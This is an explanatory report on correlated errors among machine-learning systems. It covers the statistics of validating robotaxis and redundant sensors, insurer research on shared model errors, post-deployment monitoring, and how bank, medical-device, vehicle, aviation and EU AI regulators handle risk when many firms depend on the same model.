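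One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. It criticises this and similar estimates from Mobileye and Volvo for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. The 275 million figure avoids that problem because it is calculated from the exact probability of seeing no deaths.

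If Waymo's half a million weekly trips average five miles each (an assumption), its fleet drives 130 million miles a year and would cover 275 million in about two years. That distance looked impossible in 2016 and is now feasible, but only for a company whose cars already carry passengers. Five billion miles would still take 38 years.

Comparisons based on serious injuries need fewer miles than those based on deaths, because serious injuries are more common. In the earlier example, a fleet caused 9 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have caused 100. If crashes are independent, the 95% interval around 9 is about 4 to 17, or 83% to 96% fewer crashes than human drivers. With a difference that large, chance matters less than the choice of comparison. The human figure has to come from similar roads and times of day and count the same kinds of crash.

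Even a good crash comparison provides little evidence about joint failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars that runs for two years collects 730,000 car-days of data, but over only 730 days. If no car fails in that time, the upper bound on the rate of a fault that affects one car at a time is about one in 240,000 car-days. For a fault that stops the whole fleet, each day is a single trial, so the upper bound is 3/730 a day, or about 1.5 times a year, and adding cars does not lower it. Showing that such a failure happens less than once in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without one.

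### Floods and software updates

The 3/n rule also requires the trials to resemble future use. Let s be the share of driving hours with flooded roads, q₁ the failure probability in those hours and q₀ the failure probability in all others. The overall failure rate is:

p = (1−s)q₀ + s·q₁

If the test hours include no floods, the results will be the same whether q₁ is 0 or 1. The test hours do limit s, because a long random sample without floods suggests that floods are rare in that area. A low s keeps the average risk low, but it doesn't reduce the risk on a day when a flood comes and many cars meet it together. The limit on s is also loose, since 300 days without a flood are consistent with floods on up to 1% of days, or nearly four days a year. And s changes when the company expands to a wetter city.

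A software update similarly weakens the evidence, because tests of the old version apply to the new one only where both behave alike. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) takes the strict view that any update requires restarting validation. If the fleet above gets a new version every month, each version drives about 11 million miles. If no one dies in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate is about 27 per 100 million miles, 25 times the human rate. On the strict view, a fleet updated monthly could not be shown to be as safe as human drivers unless it became much larger.

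This seems too strict for an update that changes one map label, but it is hard to tell in advance which updates matter. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, led cars to pass stopped school buses. Developers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded drives and examine every case where their decisions differ. But a recording can't show how other road users would have reacted to the new decision.

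*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes how its author and colleagues reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to ask how much the miles driven add to the confidence that engineers already have from design and earlier tests. Suppose the engineers are initially 90% sure that a car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and think there is a 10% chance that the figure is 5. After 50 million miles without a death, they should be almost 99% sure of the lower figure. The 3/n rule alone would still allow up to 6 deaths per 100 million miles.

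That conclusion depends mostly on the initial 90%, so it is only as good as the reasons for that number. The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change. The post's author accepts that this assumption is unrealistic but finds it useful for exposing overconfidence, because a safety claim that the evidence can't support even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

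### Testing two channels separately

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, proposes a way to validate a car's sensing with much less data than direct testing requires. Directly confirming that a car makes a dangerous sensing mistake less than once in a billion hours would take over a billion hours of data, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. If the car instead follows the majority of three sensing subsystems, and their errors are close enough to independent, about 100,000 examples for each subsystem would be enough.

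*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* uses a simpler example with two channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and LiDAR. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, multiplying their hourly failure rates gives an estimate of one joint failure in 100 million hours.

Multiplying the two channels' failure rates gives a result that depends on the unit of time. Using hourly rates, the result is one joint failure in 100 million hours. Using rates per minute, each channel fails once in 600,000 minutes, and the result is one joint failure in 6 billion hours. The correct rate depends on how long failures last. If failures are independent and each lasts T hours, they overlap at a rate of about 2p²T per hour, where p is each channel's hourly failure rate. The figure of 100 million hours is therefore right for failures that last about half an hour, but far too pessimistic for a detector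 that loses a pedestrian for one second.

Shared causes have a much larger effect in the other direction. The table shows results for the same two channels using the beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures that also disable its backup.

| Beta factor | Each channel alone fails once in | Both fail about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 hours | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 10,000 hours | 9 million hours |
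| 1% | 10,000 hours | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 10,000 hours | 100,000 hours |

Testing each channel separately measures only the failure rate in the middle column, which is the same in every row. A developer could test each channel for a million hours and know its failure rate precisely, but still not know which row describes the car.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence. They require only that the probability of both subsystems failing is at most c times the product of their separate failure probabilities, for some constant c. With c = 100, each subsystem has to be ten times as reliable as under independence, which makes the tests about ten times as long. The longer tests would be worthwhile if c were known, but no one knows it. If a fixed 1% of each subsystem's failures affect both, c is about 100 when each fails once in 10,000 hours and about 1,000 when each fails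 once in 100,000 hours. A value of c estimated from early, less reliable versions would then be too low for the finished product.

To estimate the shared fraction, a developer must run both channels over the same hours. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 failures of one channel, with the other working each time. At one failure in 10,000 hours, that is 3 million hours. The figure of 100 million hours requires a shared fraction of about 0.01% or less. Showing that would take about 300 million hours, so checking the shortcut's assumption would take about as much driving as the shortcut saves.

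Testing each channel separately is still worthwhile because it reveals weak channels with little testing. Physics can also support an assumption of independence for a particular trigger. Darkness blinds a camera but not a LiDAR, which provides its own light, so engineers can rule out darkness as a shared cause without millions of hours of testing. The same argument doesn't apply to heavy snow or a wrong map.

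### Counting joint failures directly

A more direct method is to run every channel on the same test cases and count the cases that all of them get wrong. Dividing this count by the total number of cases estimates the co-failure rate without assuming that the channels fail independently. The count is usually small, so the estimate needs an exact confidence interval. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, and the upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low.

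| Joint failures in 10,000 cases | Estimated co-failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.016% to 0.117% |
| 20 | 0.20% | 0.12% to 0.31% |

Suppose two detectors are each wrong on 100 of the same 10,000 test cases. If their errors were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be one, and the chance of five or more would be less than 0.4%. Five joint failures would therefore be evidence that the errors are correlated. A test of this size can reveal a strong correlation between mediocre detectors, but it is too small to confirm a joint failure rate of one in a million, whatever the result.

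Language models provide real examples because they are easy to test on the same questions. In one of Chen's smaller comparisons, all 15 models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%, with an interval of 1.9% to 5.4%. On a harder set, they were all wrong on 6 of 200, or 3.0%, with a wider interval of 1.1% to 6.4%. Chen uses the lower limit to cap how much a developer could gain by combining the models, but a safety engineer needs the upper limit because the true rate of joint failure could be that high.

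Grading errors can be a common cause of apparent failures. Chen regraded all the answers after finding that an automatic grader misread wordy ones, which had changed one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points. A wrong label in a driving dataset distorts a count of joint failures more than an average, because it can make every correct detector appear to fail at once. Engineers should check each recorded joint failure by hand, which is practical when there are only 20.

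### Tests that look for shared triggers

Random test cases contain few of the conditions that cause joint failures, so developers can save time by seeking those conditions out. The National Academies recommend starting with a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in rain, that together cover all the intended conditions of use. Developers then set a target error rate for each scenario, lower where a mistake would do more harm, and check the model against each target.

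The overall joint failure rate is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's frequency times the joint failure rate within it. Suppose fog at dusk makes up 0.1% of driving hours. If both channels record 3,000 hours of such fog without failing together, this suggests a joint failure rate in fog below one per 1,000 hours, so fog at dusk adds at most one joint failure per million hours of driving. It would take 3 million hours of ordinary driving to encounter that much fog. However, 3,000 hours recorded on one test track in the same week provide much less independent information than 3,000 hours from many places.

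Engineers can easily create some shared triggers, such as dirt on a lens, an outdated map or a lost network connection, and see which channels fail. Simulation is even easier, but virtual tests of the golf cart did not reveal that its LiDAR was unreliable in the cameras' blind spot.

The catalogue may also omit a scenario. The National Academies suggest having several teams write requirements independently, and regard good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Suppose two teams each list 40 hazards, and 32 appear on both lists. If the teams find hazards independently, there should be about 50 in total (40 × 40 / 32). The two lists contain 48 different hazards, so about two are missing from both. But both teams tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, for the same reason that separately written programs fail on the same inputs. The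 true number of missing hazards is therefore probably higher, and agreement between the teams is weaker evidence than it would be if their omissions were independent.

### A study by insurers

Insurers have their own reason to measure shared errors, since one faulty model can lead to claims from many customers at once. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) tested three ways different companies' models could develop similar errors.

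Li and Sarna work for Munich Re, which insures other insurers, and Lin works for Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB), part of the same group. On its *Generating content with AI* page, Munich Re lists the study as research on "accumulation risk" and advertises its insurance against AI products that perform worse than promised. HSB launched liability insurance for AI in March 2026. Both companies can sell more insurance if customers worry about AI errors, but they would lose money if they misjudged how often claims arrive together, so they also have a reason to estimate this accurately.

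In the first scenario, different algorithms learn from the same data. The researchers trained six types of model to predict the average house value in California districts, using 16,512 districts for training and 4,128 for testing. The errors of every pair were positively correlated. The correlations were strong (above 0.7, by the study's convention) among two methods based on decision trees and a third that adds up a separate curve for each input. The two neural networks also made errors similar to each other's and to those of a simple linear model.

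Results for photographs were more mixed. Networks of the same type made similar errors, but convolutional networks, which are designed for images, made errors that correlated only weakly with those of other types. Correlations were more widespread among eight language models that the researchers adapted to judge the sentiment of financial news. The researchers attribute this to the models' common basic design.

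In the second scenario, companies use the same algorithm and data but slightly different inputs. The researchers trained eight housing models, each leaving out a different one of the eight inputs. The models' errors were all moderately to strongly correlated. Four models were especially similar because they all kept the most informative inputs (longitude, latitude and median income), and removing an input that contributes little barely changes the model.

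In the third scenario, companies adapt the same base model to different tasks. The researchers adapted eight image models to four sets of pictures, and eight language models to four sets of texts, then compared error rates. A base model that did well on one set of pictures tended to do well on the others. Error rates were also correlated across the three text tasks about sentiment or emotion, but they were less correlated with error rates on the fourth task, sorting news by topic.

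This last result shows that a better base model helps on several tasks, but it doesn't show that two products fail on the same day or the same input. Each correlation is based on only eight base models, several of them closely related. Even if the eight were independent, a measured correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94.

The other two scenarios do compare errors on the same cases, but they do not adjust for cases that are hard for every model, which is the baseline problem that Jo and colleagues describe. Li and colleagues also used small samples, such as 2,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, and did not optimise the models' accuracy. They mention medicine doses and connected cars as motivation, but tested neither. The study is good evidence that shared data and inputs can produce correlated errors, but its results are a poor guide to how large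 the correlation is in a hospital or a car.

The study calculates correlations but not the distribution of losses, which an insurer needs to set its reserves. Correlations alone aren't enough, because the "bad day" and "lockstep" patterns have the same correlation. An insurer that covered those 1,000 devices at $1 million a claim and held $200 million in reserve could pay the bad-day losses of around $109 million, but not the $1 billion in losses that the lockstep pattern produces on one occasion in 1,000.

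*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) points out that the mathematical tools for modelling extreme joint losses are mature, but there are no loss records from AI catastrophes to fit them to. It suggests borrowing figures from cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases. Those figures may help estimate server failures, but they contain little information about how often several hospitals' models miss the same tumours. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adds that, unlike a hurricane, a fault in a widely used base model may have no outside trigger and no measurement, such as wind speed, that helps predict the damage.

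*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) proposes an experiment to test how much a shared pretrained component correlates the errors of different insurers' models. It would compare models that share the component with models trained separately, using the same insured properties, storms, company data and later modelling steps. Any difference in correlation would therefore come from the shared component and not from cases that are hard for every model. Repeating the comparison after each insurer adapts the component to its own claims would show how much of the correlation remains. The same design would work for hospitals that adapt one imaging model to their own scans.

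### Monitoring after deployment

Once a system is in use, its operator can look for drift, a change over time in the cases a model receives or in how those cases relate to outcomes. Drift can raise the error rate even if the model doesn't change, for example when rare cases become common. The National Academies argue that any system in an open environment needs a continuing process that detects unfamiliar situations, collects data on them and retrains the model. This process helps with problems that appear gradually, but it is too slow for a trigger that reaches the whole fleet on the day it first appears.

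Daily records can also reveal correlation before a serious joint failure. Rearranging the variance formula from the first section gives:

r = [V/(np(1−p)) − 1]/(n−1)

Here V is the variance of the daily number of failures among n devices, and p is the average failure probability. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars makes an average of ten requests for help a day in total, with at most one per car. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation of the daily total should be about 3.1. If the logged standard deviation is 10.4, the correlation between cars is about 0.01, and the operator should look for what the days with many requests have in common.

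A record with no total failures is less informative. In the lockstep pattern, the true correlation is 0.1, but there is a 90% chance that the first 100 days pass without a total failure. The correlation estimated from the log would then be about 0.001, a hundred times too low, because nearly all of the true correlation comes from total failures.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they allow faster estimates. An operator can log every case in which one channel failed and another caught the mistake, in addition to the incidents it must report by law. Disagreements between channels are easy to collect automatically, but they don't include joint failures, because channels that make the same mistake raise no alarm. Suppose two detectors are each wrong on 1.05% of objects and both are wrong on 0.05%, so they disagree on 2%. After the developer retrains both on the same new data, each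 is wrong on 1% and both are wrong on 0.75%. Disagreements fall to 0.5%, which looks like a large improvement, but joint failures have become 15 times as common. Only an independent check of cases on which the detectors agree would reveal the increase.

In hospitals, joint misses may take years to appear. In the earlier example, the model and the radiologist both missed 70 of 1,000 tumours, a co-failure rate of 7%. If only 30 of those 70 are found within two years, the measured rate is 30 out of 960 known tumours, or 3.1%, less than half the true rate.

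The model's alerts also distort the records. In the earlier example, where treatment after an alert halved deaths, a drift monitor would show the model predicting twice as many deaths as occur. It would show the same pattern if healthier patients had started coming to the hospital. Retraining would be right if the patients had changed, but if treatment had prevented the deaths, retraining could switch off an alert that works. The monitor therefore also needs records of alerts and treatments.

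Restrictions on driving have a similar effect. After Waymo barred its cars from higher-speed roads when flooding was likely, fewer cars would encounter a flooded lane, whether or not the software had improved. A year without flood incidents would show that the restriction worked, but it would be little evidence of how the cars would behave in a flood that wasn't forecast.

### Where a safety case depends on independence

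Developers bring this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires one. The National Academies describe its approach as supporting every safety claim with evidence and reasoning, and updating the argument as the system changes. For example, a developer might claim that a car is safe on freeways in good weather, divide that into claims about detecting obstacles, recognising bad weather and stopping safely, and support each with test results.

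People usually assume independence when they combine two claims in a safety argument, often without saying so. Suppose there is fog in 1% of driving hours, the car's fog detector misses it in 5% of those hours, and the driving model is dangerous in 10% of them. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of one hour of dangerous driving in undetected fog per 20,000 hours driven. But suppose all the errors occur in the densest tenth of foggy hours, where the detector misses the fog half the time and the driving model is always dangerous. The average error rates in fog are the same, but the car now drives dangerously in undetected fog for one hour in every 2,000. Reviewers could approve each claim separately even though the combined estimate is too low by a factor of ten.

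A safety case should state the co-failure rate it relies on and support it with tests of both parts on the same cases. Several pairs in a typical system need this, such as a main sensor and its backup, or a driving model and the remote operator who sees the road through the same cameras.

A model and its novelty detector are the pair most likely to escape notice. The detector should raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. The National Academies explain that deep learning tends to represent only the features its training task required. If the vehicles in the training data never differed in a certain way, the system may not represent that difference. The model can then misclassify a new kind of vehicle while the novelty detector fails to flag it, because both lack the same information.

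The test data can also share a weakness with the model. If the developers who overlooked a situation in training also choose the test cases, they may omit it again, and the model may pass even though it is unsafe in that situation. The National Academies therefore recommend that a separate team specify and collect the test data. They also acknowledge that some assumptions, such as that known novelties resemble future ones, cannot be checked before deployment. A safety case can at least list those assumptions and the observations in use that would show they are false.

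A safety argument can be sound for a single car but incomplete for a fleet. San Francisco's blackout contradicted the unstated assumption that enough people would be available to answer when Waymo cars stopped at dark signals and asked for help, though it did not contradict the claim that a car could stop and ask. To cover that assumption, the safety case would need an estimate of how many cars could ask at once, the longest safe wait, and a test in which hundreds of requests arrive in the same minute.

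## How regulators handle model risk, and where joint failure falls between them

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard, so regulators mostly decide whether anyone outside a company checks its assumptions about joint failure. Most regulators assess one firm or one product at a time. This can catch a weakness in a single company's model, but there may be no one responsible for finding a weakness that several companies share.

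### US bank guidance before and after April 2026

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the 2011 guidance together. Under it, a bank should keep an inventory of its models and have each one validated by people who did not build it. Models should also face effective challenge, which is critical review by competent, independent people with the authority to force changes. A review can fail if any of these qualities is missing. An analyst may see that a model understates losses but lack the authority to stop its use, and an executive with that authority may not be independent because their bonus depends on the model's approval.

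The guidance was never law, but examiners long treated it as if it were, according to the law firm Davis Polk. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists other documents withdrawn the same day, including an examiners' handbook on model risk and 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

The replacement keeps inventories, validation and effective challenge as good practice, but supervisors will not criticize a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice, so they will probably intervene later than before. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its mortgage model can no longer object just because the guidance recommends validation. The examiner has to show that the omission is unsafe.

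The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The 2011 version had no size threshold, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) points out. Smaller banks now generally fall outside the guidance unless their models are unusually widespread or complex, or their business goes beyond ordinary community banking.

A threshold based on the size of each bank can miss a large shared error. If a hundred banks with $10 billion each in assets all buy the same credit model, a fault in it could affect as much lending as a fault at a single $1 trillion bank, yet the guidance would generally leave out all hundred. Small firms may also be the most likely to share a supplier. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the UK forum on AI in finance thought smaller firms were more comfortable relying on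 outside products.

Large banks have a different problem, because some of the checks recommended to them work less well when models share errors. If a model's theory is hard to assess, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest comparing it with other models. Agreement is reassuring only if the models would have made different mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same ones. The agencies also recommend comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, but a lender can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or training data, so it can't easily tell whether a competitor's product has the same origins.

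### A separate framework for generative and agentic AI

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which acts by itself towards a goal. The agencies said both were too new and changing too fast to include. They said they would publish a joint request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

On 12 June the request was still only a plan, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and to say whether they could switch it off in an emergency. The FDIC has published its own request for information, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it concerns examinations of banks' computer systems and does not replace the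 joint request.

On 4 November the OCC, acting on its own, issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI, following a presidential order. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) describes its subject as AI used in ordinary business, such as lending and payments, not a future technology. The law firm Mayer Brown calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The firm's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) says the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI, while the April guidance covers other models.

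According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. That makes it even less demanding than the guidance, but it is still a useful guide to what examiners may ask. Examiners should judge a system mainly by what it can do and how closely people oversee it, so an agent that can start customer payments may be riskier than a more advanced model that drafts internal documents. The OCC also recognises that validating a model once may not be enough if its supplier keeps changing it.

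Under the OCC framework summarised in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. Its risk assessments may consider how systems depend on each other, and its internal reports may include concentrations. An examiner could use these points to discover that a bank runs its lending, fraud checks and customer service on one supplier's model. To discover that forty banks depend on that supplier, the OCC would have to combine its examiners' findings from each bank. It is well placed to do this for the banks it supervises, but the framework is a tool for examining them individually.

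### The UK's rules and its view of the whole system

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its own principles, SS1/23, in May 2023. They took effect a year later for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. They cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage from known weaknesses.

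SS1/23 also sets expectations rather than legal rules, but the PRA actively uses it in supervision. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the principles apply to any technology and deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The PRA has discussed with large firms' chief risk officers how to apply the principles to learned models, including how to explain outputs and keep validation independent. Members of the UK forum have discussed applying them to generative models and to the instructions users give those models. The same language model could therefore fall under a bank's model risk rules in London but outside the main US guidance in New York.

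SS1/23 concerns each bank's own models. Another part of the Bank of England, the Financial Policy Committee, is responsible for risks to the financial system as a whole. In April 2025 it warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) gives the example of an unknown error in an open-source component or data library that many firms use. These firms might all charge too little for risky loans, lose money together and then cut lending to everyone. The committee compared this to the 2008 financial crisis, which came partly from collective mispricing of risk.

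The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that financial firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the financial system. The main reason it gives is that firms had decided the risks of using unpredictable systems for core decisions, such as who gets a loan, outweighed the likely gains.

This finding is reassuring, but it covers only "advanced" AI, which the committee took to mean complex deep learning, generative AI and agentic AI. In 2025, insurers already widely used simpler learned models to set prices, and some banks used them in lending. Those models can also share a weakness. Surveys may not reveal it, because about half of the firms that answered the Bank's 2024 survey only partly understood the AI they used.

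The finding also depends on firms remaining cautious, and the committee expects that to change, perhaps quickly. It warned that a firm deciding whether to use AI agents in payments or trading might ignore harm to others, such as more fraud or sharper market movements. It therefore asked for further work on both uses. By October, the Bank and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because officials feared that AI would cause serious disruption sooner than they had previously expected, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

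The Bank and its counterparts abroad are using simulations to study when AI trading agents might herd, making the same trades at the same time, and worsen a market fall. They may also study how to design the agents' goals to take account of public policy. An agent that aims only to limit its own losses might sell into a falling market, as the funds of August 2007 did. Simulations can show that herding is possible, but they can indicate how likely it is only if the simulated agents resemble the ones firms use.

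### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many learned models as medical devices before hospitals can buy them. A significant change to a device normally needs a new application, which slows frequent retraining. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new application.

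For example, the maker of a tumour detector might plan to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. It could promise to release a new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. Using the detector on a different organ would fall outside the plan and normally need a new review. The law is binding, but the FDA's detailed guidance on these plans, finalised in December 2024, contains recommendations.

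A change plan covers one manufacturer's device. The FDA recommends considering how the planned changes affect each other and their combined effect, but a manufacturer can't assess a competitor's changes in the same way. Two companies could each improve their detectors under approved plans while the detectors became more likely to miss the same tumours, as happened with the two retrained detectors in the earlier example.

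The FDA's guidance allows a manufacturer to release either one update for every hospital or versions adapted to each site. A single update is easier to test, but any new fault in it reaches every hospital. Local versions may fail on different cases, but each is used on fewer patients, which leaves less evidence for detecting a fault.

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their marketed devices may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. These reports are more likely to capture a ventilator that stops than a model that misses a faint tumour, because people may never connect the late diagnosis with the old scan. The FDA can require monitoring of a particular device, but for learned devices in general it has relied mainly on recommendations. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure these devices' performance in real use, including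 how to detect drift. A 2016 law exempts from FDA oversight certain hospital programs whose advice a doctor can independently check.

### Cars and aircraft

US car makers certify their own vehicles, so a company doesn't need federal approval of its driving software before release. After release, manufacturers have five working days to report a safety defect to NHTSA and must offer a remedy, and NHTSA can order a recall if they refuse. Since 2021 the agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems.

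Crash reports leave out joint failures that don't cause a collision, such as the stoppages during San Francisco's blackout. Recalls cover more. For example, the Waymo recalls over closed freeway lanes followed incidents without collisions. But recall law covers vehicle defects, and a shortage of people to answer the cars' requests is hard to describe as a defect in any car. State permits can fill part of this gap because they apply to the operator's whole service, as California's freeway ban did.

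Many other countries use rules agreed at the United Nations, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane without constant supervision. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, with a vote scheduled for June 2026. The draft calls for a safety case, an audited system for managing safety, and monitoring of vehicles in use. UN vehicle regulations bind the countries that apply them, but the US isn't part of that system. Like a recall, an approval applies to one manufacturer's vehicles.

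Aviation has the most explicit rules about joint failure inside a product. Makers of large airliners must show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and must look for shared causes that could disable both a system and its backup. These rules work only if engineers recognise which failures matter. Before the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing had underestimated what a false reading from a single sensor could cause.

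In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed standards for learned models in aviation. They centre on evidence about the data, training and testing, because engineers can't trace learned parameters back to written requirements as they can with ordinary code. The proposal was a first step towards rules for particular uses and didn't bind manufacturers. If EASA applies its existing checks for shared causes of failure to a learned model and its backup, a manufacturer would have to consider whether both learned from the same images. That would help within one aircraft, but models from two manufacturers could still make the same errors if their training data were similar.

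### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be suitably accurate and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions technical redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve resilience. It sets no limit on how often a system and its backup may fail together, so two channels with nearly identical errors could appear to provide redundancy. A careful assessor could still reject such a design as insufficiently resilient.

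Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The hospital example, in which successful treatment led a retrained model to stop its alerts, involves a similar problem, but it is unclear whether the duty would apply. The developers there trained a new version on new records, which may not count as a system that "continues to learn". The predictions also matched the records, so they would be biased only if leaving out the effect of treatment counted as bias.

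The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety laws. But Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the laws that cover those vehicles.

Two other parts of the Act cover more than a single product. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines partly by whether they can spread through the products built on a model. The second requirement could cover a fault in a language model that hundreds of companies use. It probably would not apply to a specialised imaging model, even if most hospitals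 in a country used products based on it.

### Does regulation by firm or product miss shared dependence?

Suppose ten banks each have a model with a 1% chance of a serious error in any year, and their supervisor accepts that risk. If the errors are independent, three or more banks will have one in the same year about once in 9,000 years. If all ten use the same model, all ten will have one at the same time about once a century. The criticism is correct to this extent, because a supervisor who reviews each bank separately could receive ten equally good reports in both cases. A review of one bank doesn't show whether the others use the same model.

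The supervisor could find a common supplier by comparing the banks' inventories, provided every bank named its suppliers, but could not tell from them whether different suppliers had started from the same base model without disclosing it. Kim and colleagues found an unexplained match between a Google model and a Writer model that may be such a case.

Regulators can also oversee suppliers that many firms share. In the UK, the Treasury can designate outside suppliers as "critical third parties" if their failure could threaten the financial system, and financial regulators then oversee their services to the sector directly. A single supplier's mistake can affect many firms at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world, as well as important banking and payment services.

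The UK had not used this power by 1 April 2026, when Breeden told a parliamentary committee that the Treasury was still gathering evidence. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. In November 2025 the EU, which has a similar regime, designated its first critical technology suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

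These regimes suit outages better than shared errors. Every customer knows within minutes if a supplier's model goes offline, but if the model keeps running and underestimates the risk of a certain type of loan, the service looks normal until borrowers default. Regulators could treat persistent wrong answers as a failure of the service, but they would first have to detect the errors. Members of the UK forum also expected some correlated failures even where firms' models differ, for example because fast, autonomous systems depend on the same outside services. Designating one model supplier would not prevent these failures.

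Some emergency controls could create a joint failure. Several forum members worried that switching off a malfunctioning system might block payments across the financial system. A bank examiner might reasonably approve each bank's off switch without asking what would happen if twenty banks used theirs on the same afternoon. Robotaxis posed the same problem during San Francisco's blackout.

Recalls are a stronger counterexample, because they can cover the same part across several companies. Takata's airbag inflators, some of which exploded and killed people, were in cars sold in the US by 19 manufacturers, and NHTSA coordinated recalls of about 67 million of them. Aviation regulators can act just as widely, as they did in 2019 when they grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after its second crash. These powers work when investigators can trace a fault to a component or design that they can identify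 in every affected vehicle. If two companies' models picked up the same weakness from similar data, there is no part number to identify the other vehicles that have it. Recalls also usually begin after a fault has appeared, so they limit how often it repeats but may not prevent the first joint failure.

System-wide exercises can reveal some problems earlier. The Bank of England presents banks and investment funds with the same hypothetical shock, asks how each would respond, and studies the combined effect. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise cash by selling £2 billion of bonds, but the likely buyers could absorb only £8 billion in total. Each plan is reasonable alone, but together the funds would be trying to sell £20 billion. An exercise could reveal this even if nobody knew whether the funds use similar models. An earlier exercise of this kind covered forced selling by firms that had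 borrowed to invest.

The Bank also has data that no single fund could collect. In March 2026 it reported that hedge funds had cut their net borrowing against UK government bonds by 21%, or £19 billion, after war broke out in the Middle East. It could also see that a small number of funds with similar strategies did much of this borrowing. This is good evidence that a regulator can monitor similar behaviour across firms, although the similarity was in the funds' investments and may not have come from learned models.

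The Financial Policy Committee can also require banks to hold extra capital. In March 2026 it kept one such buffer at 2% of risk-adjusted UK exposures, so a bank with £100 billion of these exposures had to hold £2 billion. The committee sets this buffer with the economic cycle in mind, but the capital could also absorb losses from a shared model error, even one nobody had predicted. Medicine has no real equivalent, because money set aside by a hospital can't undo a late diagnosis.

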